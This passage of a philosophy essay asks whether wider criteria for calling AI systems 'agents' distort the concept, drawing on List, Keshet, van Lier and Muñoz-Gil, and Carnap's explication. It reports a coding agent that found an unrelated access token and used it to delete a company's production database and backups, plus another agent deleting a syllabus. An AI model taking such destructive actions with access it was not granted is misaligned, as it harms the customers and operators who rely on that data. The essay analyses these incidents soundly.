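The sepsis experiment suggests that how agents are organised matters more than how many there are. Teams without a safety lead had a stated goal of catching nearly all cases, but often nobody checked whether the finished program met it. It would be odd to say that such a team was pursuing that goal, even if each programmer was pursuing its own part of the task. When one agent was responsible for checking the whole program and had the authority to change it, the team came much closer to behaving like a single agent with that goal. A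 criterion based on goal-directed behaviour could therefore count a team with a safety lead as an agent but not a team without one, although both ran on the same model.

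## Whether a wider use of the word agent distorts the concept

A test that counts a team of programs as an agent only when one member is in charge of safety is fairly far from the ordinary use of the word. According to the reply from present systems, such departures can go too far. Figà-Talamanca rejects Floridi and Sanders's criterion because of what it implies about existing machines, regardless of what it may allow later. One can extend his objection into a dilemma for every non-internalist criterion.

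### The reply as a dilemma

1. A criterion either counts some of today's artificial systems as agents or counts none of them.
2. If it counts some, it is so loose that it also counts things nobody thinks act, and this distorts the concept.
3. If it counts none, it shows only that artificial agency is a bare possibility, because nothing in the definition excludes it.
4. So in neither case does the criterion give us a good reason to think that machines could become agents.

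Premise 2 is true of Floridi and Sanders's criterion, which can admit a paint that reacts to vibrations. It isn't true in general, because criteria don't lie on a single scale from loose to strict. The self-maintenance test admits a bacterium and excludes a chess program, while a test that required planning would do the reverse. A criterion could admit a coding agent that works for hours and still exclude the paint, for instance by requiring a system to find new means to its goal when the old ones stop working.

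Premise 3 is more plausible for self-maintenance, since nobody knows how to build software that keeps itself going. But engineers can also use a strict criterion to identify what is missing. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but they named two existing designs that, by their criterion, might produce an agent if combined.

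### Two meanings of "fit"

The demand that a criterion fit present systems could mean that it must classify them correctly, or that it must count them as agents.

It is fair to expect any criterion for agency, including one that requires a mind, to classify known cases correctly. If it fails on those, we have little reason to trust it on disputed ones. The known cases include healthy adults and cats, which are agents, and rocks and paint, which are not. Philosophers disagree about whether today's AI agents act, so these systems are not known cases. A critic can therefore fault a criterion for counting paint as an agent, but needs a further argument to fault it for including or excluding a coding agent.

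Requiring a criterion for agency to count present systems as agents begs the question, as does requiring it to exclude them all. The test in *Defining Agency* excludes every current language model. If no current language model acts, that result is correct, yet the test would fail the first requirement because of it.

The requirement is reasonable only against people who have already said that existing machines are agents, as Floridi and Sanders did. Figà-Talamanca can hold them to that claim, but others need not consider a criterion a failure because no present system meets it. The dilemma is supposed to apply to everyone, and it seems to do so partly because it shifts from one meaning of "fit" to the other.

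### What would count as distortion

A criterion distorts the concept of an agent if the word no longer does the work people need it for. Much of that work consists of supporting inferences. If people learn that a woman did something, and that it didn't merely happen to her, they usually assume that:

- her reasons can explain what she did;
- she could have done otherwise;
- others can ask her to justify it;
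- she can be at fault for it.

It is hard to say what "could have done otherwise" means. List makes it a condition of free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* and discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when the Church told him to renounce his criticism. In List's view, Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Likewise, a judge who distinguishes a deliberate crime from harm done by a sleepwalker asks whether the person had ordinary choice and control, not whether they could have broken the laws of nature. List proposes to ask the same question about machines.

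The four inferences don't all hold even for uncontroversial agents. A cat that pushes a glass off a table could have left it there, but nobody asks it for a justification. If every agent had to be capable of fault, the everyday use of the word for animals and toddlers would already distort the concept.

A criterion can still distort the concept in two ways. It can include things for which none of the four inferences hold, so that "agent" means little more than "cause". It can also include things for which only some of them hold, while people continue to draw all four because the word is the same.

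### An AI agent that deletes a customer's files

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms then couldn't find the records of customers who had arrived to collect a car.

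The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes how the deletion happened. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to run a deletion command. The system neither required confirmation nor limited what the token could do. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying".

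An observer who records the coding agent's commands but not its code would count it as an agent under Floridi and Sanders's criterion. None of the four inferences follows from this. The observer learns that the deletion came from this system and did harm, but could learn the same about a deletion caused by a faulty disk.

The explanatory criteria support more. If the agent was trying to clear the mismatch and took the deletion to be a safe way to do it, that would explain why it went looking for a token. Its confession is weak evidence for this, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whatever caused it. Engineers could get better evidence by rebuilding the situation with copied data and running it many times, sometimes with a note that the token controls live records. If the agent deleted the data without the note but stopped to ask when the note was there, then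 what it took the token to control would have affected what it did, which is close to List's condition of causal control. It could also, in a good sense, have done otherwise, because asking was among its options. But this wouldn't show whether the agent was justified or at fault, since a chess computer's aims also explain its moves and nobody holds it to account for them.

On the self-maintenance view, the coding agent didn't act, since its survival didn't depend on the result. Yet a machine that passed this test might not support the last two inferences either. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent on this view. Its swimming serves a purpose, but it doesn't weigh reasons, so nobody can ask it for a justification. Enactivists therefore stretch the word as well, though few people object, probably because nobody is tempted to blame a bacterium.

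All four inferences hold for anything that meets the demanding social criteria. If a system can answer for what it did, it can give its reasons, and others can fairly say that it should have acted differently. It is doubtful that the coding agent meets these criteria. Its confession has the form of an answer. So does the apology in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where a Claude agent wrote that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". But unless somebody stores the apology or changes the system, the incident has no effect on the next conversation.

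*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that employers' use of background checks and progressive discipline presupposes a person who persists over time and is responsible for her choices. A company can use an AI agent's past failures to estimate its reliability, as engineers do with any software, but it shouldn't treat those failures as evidence of character.

In the table, "no" means that passing the test doesn't by itself support the inference.

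| Criterion | Does the coding agent pass? | Its reasons explain the act | It could have done otherwise | It can justify itself | It can be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes, if one records only its commands | No | No | No | No |
| Explanatory | Probably | Yes | Yes, if asking first was a real option | No | No |
| Self-maintenance | No | No, only a purpose does | No | No | No |
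| Social (demanding) | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but he also blamed systemic failures and called for safeguards in the infrastructure. These statements are compatible, because the agent's goal may explain the deletion even if the fault lies with people who gave it the power to delete the data without a check. The word "agent" is misleading here only if someone assumes that this explanation also settles who was at fault.

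### Evidence of distortion

Researchers have complained for decades that "agent" is losing its meaning. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a 1995 warning that it might become a "noise term". Bent cites two papers from one recent AI conference. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they are programs that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. A benchmark for one kind may be useless for the other, and policymakers may adopt whichever definition they come across.

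Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps that it adapts to circumstances, and keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Researchers would then grade whatever qualifies on five dimensions, much as Dung does. A robot vacuum cleaner meets the minimum requirements, but basic chatbots don't. The vacuum cleaner is an awkward example because Bent says it can't improve with experience, although even the lowest grade for learning involves some updating.

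This is good evidence that engineers use the word inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they have damaged the concept philosophers care about. Bent deliberately uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" and leaves the philosophical concept alone. Words often have a technical sense that does no harm to the ordinary one. Chemists, for example, call some substances agents, and nobody takes this to mean that the substances can justify what they do.

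The harm comes when people confuse the two senses. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the word "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while being able to retreat to the technical meaning if someone objects. They cite Google's description of AI agents as software that can "make decisions, learn, and adapt", and a headline that asks who is to blame when AI agents "screw up". The technical sense doesn't imply intention or responsibility, but readers can only understand the headline if they have begun to think about both.

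LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that anyone has to intend this effect, and they accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in computer science. Their evidence fits the kind of distortion in which people draw all four inferences from a word that supports only some of them. They are less convincing when they say that an "agentic" system's apparent initiative is not autonomy because the system is simply a loop. List's point about neurons applies here too, since describing the parts of a system doesn't establish whether the whole acts.

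Confusion about who is an agent can harm people as well as give machines too much credit. Facal reports that at the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel described "agentic distrust", the growing suspicion that whoever one is talking to may not be a real agent. Someone used to dismissing chatbots' apologies may dismiss a human stranger's too. If that happened often, people would lose part of what they need the concept for, even if its definition had not changed.

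### Sampling and choosing

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, objects to the wider use of "agent" at a more basic level. Keshet argues that:

1. moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments;
2. such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own;
3. agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility;
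4. language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own;
5. so language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. When a woman looks into the yard and thinks a dog is there, her thought is about the dog for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that displays 22°C when the room is colder is malfunctioning, not mistaken, and its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet holds that a language model's text is like the thermometer's display.

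The title refers to how a model produces text. Suppose that during a task, a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a command that asks the user for permission and 0.3 to one that deletes the data. The program then draws one at random. A different draw would have had a different result, but that doesn't mean the model could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for blame, because a random draw isn't a decision.

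This is right, but it settles less than the title suggests. Engineers can remove the random draw by making the system always take the most probable option, and doing so would neither create nor destroy an agent. The important question is whether the calculation that made deletion fairly likely was a response to reasons. Keshet says it wasn't, because statistical patterns govern it. But a process could be statistical in its details and still respond to reasons. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models changed their medical decisions roughly as they should when missing a disease became more or less serious. Keshet can answer that these models don't recognise the seriousness as a reason, and the dispute then returns to whether they have minds.

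Keshet also replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Many functionalists would agree, because they define a mental state by its relations to other internal states as well as to inputs and outputs. To refute them, Keshet would need to show that the right internal organisation could exist without intrinsic intentionality, and the thermometer example is too simple to show this.

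Keshet's argument concludes that language models can't be morally responsible, so it supports a "no" in the column for fault. It doesn't show that they can't act, since a cat may not bear commitments either and still acts. It also leaves open whether later machines could be responsible, since Keshet allows that physical processes might realise intrinsic intentionality. The argument rules out calling a language model an agent only if the word is taken to imply moral responsibility.

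### A concept based on adult humans

A wider use of the word "agent" can distort the concept only if there is a natural concept of agency to distort. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that philosophers have usually treated human agency as the standard for all agency. They cite an account on which an agent must act intentionally, which requires beliefs and desires. They object that this account excludes most animals as well as machines, and so misrepresents agents in general. If they are right, a wider criterion may correct a distortion that philosophers introduced by taking all their examples from adult humans. Participants at the IVADO symposium similarly questioned whether the emphasis on self-reflection belongs to one culture's idea of a person.

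They don't conclude that anything goes. In their view, a system with some agent-like features differs in kind from an agent, so they defend a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does must depend on three things that its own actions keep changing:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has itself learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways it can interact with its surroundings;
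- its external environment.

An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try the stone on other objects.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged two systems from 2023 by this standard. Coscientist used a language model to search the web, write code and run chemical reactions in a real laboratory, but it reset after each experiment and kept no history of its own. The 25 or so characters in the simulated town of Smallville did keep memories, and changed their plans when one of them invited others to a Valentine's party, but they could act only inside the simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed a system that would combine the two and could also learn to use new tools or write its own. They thought suitable systems might exist by the time their paper appeared.

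The AI agents of 2026 often keep notes, act on the world and write their own tools, so some may pass. The six agents in *OpenLife* are plausible candidates because they had no assigned task and started their own projects. It is harder to judge whether their goals were authentic, meaning that they came from the agents' own experience rather than manipulation, because the researchers had rewritten the agents' instructions.

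Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold for agency because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. Someone whose cat likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there. They add that people rely on machines but trust agents like themselves. These examples count against a single threshold, because the cat is an agent but its owner doesn't trust it to leave the mugs alone. A particular kind of agency would justify trusting a machine, and a machine could cross their threshold without having that kind.

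Their threshold also excludes single-celled organisms, because how these react depends on their kind rather than on what each has learned. The enactivists, however, use a bacterium as their model agent. Both accounts are careful attempts to free the concept of an agent from its human model, yet they disagree about one of the simplest candidates. It is therefore hard to believe that either has merely uncovered the natural concept, and both are partly proposals about how to use the word.

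### Revising a concept on purpose

Proposals of this kind can be legitimate. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one, fruitful in science or philosophy, and as simple as the other aims allow. The new concept can be similar enough without covering all the same things. Biologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, because a concept of fish that excludes whales is more useful in biology.

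An explication can also divide a concept. Carnap distinguished two things scientists could mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. Let P(H) be the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) its probability afterwards.

- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) > t, where t is some fixed threshold.
- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a disease from 5% to 30%, and the threshold for absolute confirmation is 50%. The test has confirmed the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox, because some of the principles are true of incremental confirmation and others of absolute confirmation.

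Using "act" in two senses can easily lead to a similar mistake about the coding agent. Someone might argue that the agent acted against clear rules, that anyone who does so is at fault, and that the agent was therefore at fault. The first claim may be true if acting means pursuing a goal, and the second may be true if acting means doing something one can answer for, but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

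P. F. Strawson, whose essay on resentment shaped the social criteria, made the charge of distortion in a general form when he objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing valuable is lost when a clearer question replaces them. His reply works well for the question of whether a thermostat "really" acts, since we can say everything of interest about thermostats without answering it. It works less well for questions of fault. The rental firms that lost their bookings wanted to know who should answer for the loss, and their question didn't come from confusion about language. A new concept of agency that leaves out this question is acceptable only if some other concept covers it.

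The purpose of the revision matters too. Brun (2015) describes explication as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes, as opposed to other ones. A safety researcher who defines agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change has a theoretical purpose, and her definition may help her predict which systems will work around an obstacle. A company that calls its product an agent to make it sound capable can't defend that usage by citing her definition, because its purpose is different.

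Floridi and Sanders's criterion does well on exactness and simplicity but badly on similarity, because it loses the contrast between what the paint does and what happens to it. The explanatory criteria keep more of that contrast. Under them, one can distinguish the coding agent deleting data in pursuit of a goal from a power cut corrupting the same data while the agent is running.

### Minimal, intentional and rational agency

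Jeff Sebo divides agency into minimal, intentional and rational forms. This division can be read as an explication that splits the concept into parts, each of which would support some of the four inferences. A minimal agent's behaviour can be explained by its goals. An intentional agent has beliefs and desires, so its own reasons explain what it does, and it can choose among the options it represents. Only a rational agent, which can revise its reasons, can justify its actions or be at fault.

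The coding agent is probably a minimal agent. Instrumentalists and realists about belief may disagree about whether it is also an intentional agent. Its confession is poor evidence of rational agency unless the system behaves differently as a result.

Dividing agency into levels doesn't settle which machines have it. Formosa and colleagues also use three levels of agency (basic, autonomous and moral), but they argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They and Sebo disagree about whether goals that came from programming can be a system's own, and changing the labels won't resolve that disagreement.

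A critic could say that separating minimal agency from fuller kinds concedes the point. People who asked whether machines might become agents probably wanted to know whether machines would one day make choices and answer for what they do. Telling them that machines are already minimal agents may seem to answer an easier question. This is a real concession, because a criterion that mentions neither beliefs nor desires can establish minimal agency at most, unless one adds an instrumentalist theory of belief or an account of answerability that doesn't require a mind. Without such an addition, an argument from that criterion to the conclusion that machines are responsible changes the subject.

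Distinguishing minimal agents from agents who are expected to justify their actions answers the objection that a wider use of "agent" distorts the concept, because people already make this distinction. They say that a cat, a toddler and a judge all act, but they expect a justification only from the judge. People lower their expectations for animals without thinking, but they do so less reliably for machines that talk, which is a good reason to make the difference explicit with the word "minimal".

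All three kinds of agent share the contrast between what a system does and what happens to it. If they had nothing in common, the division would fail, because "agent" would have unrelated meanings, like "ball", which can mean a toy or a dance. A criterion for minimal agency therefore has to preserve at least that contrast. The paint example shows that Floridi and Sanders's criterion doesn't always preserve it, so that criterion does distort the concept.

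### What the reply establishes

The weak version of the objection from future systems is that any denial of agency to machines holds only until somebody builds one with the missing feature. The reply refutes this for criteria that get clear cases wrong, because if a criterion already counts the paint as an agent, a later machine that satisfies it may be no more of an agent than the paint is. The reply does not refute the weak version for criteria that classify the clear cases correctly, even if they exclude every existing machine. It does show that we learn little from the weak version until its defenders say which kind of agency the later machine would have.

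On the strong version, an account of agency is defective if an artificial system could ever satisfy it. Although the reply is also critical of non-internalist criteria, it counts against the strong version if it is read as a demand for correct classification. On that reading, a criterion is tested against known cases, and a machine that nobody has built is not a known case. A criterion that misclassifies known cases is defective for that reason, whether or not a future machine could satisfy it, and the reply gives no reason to reject a criterion that classifies them correctly.
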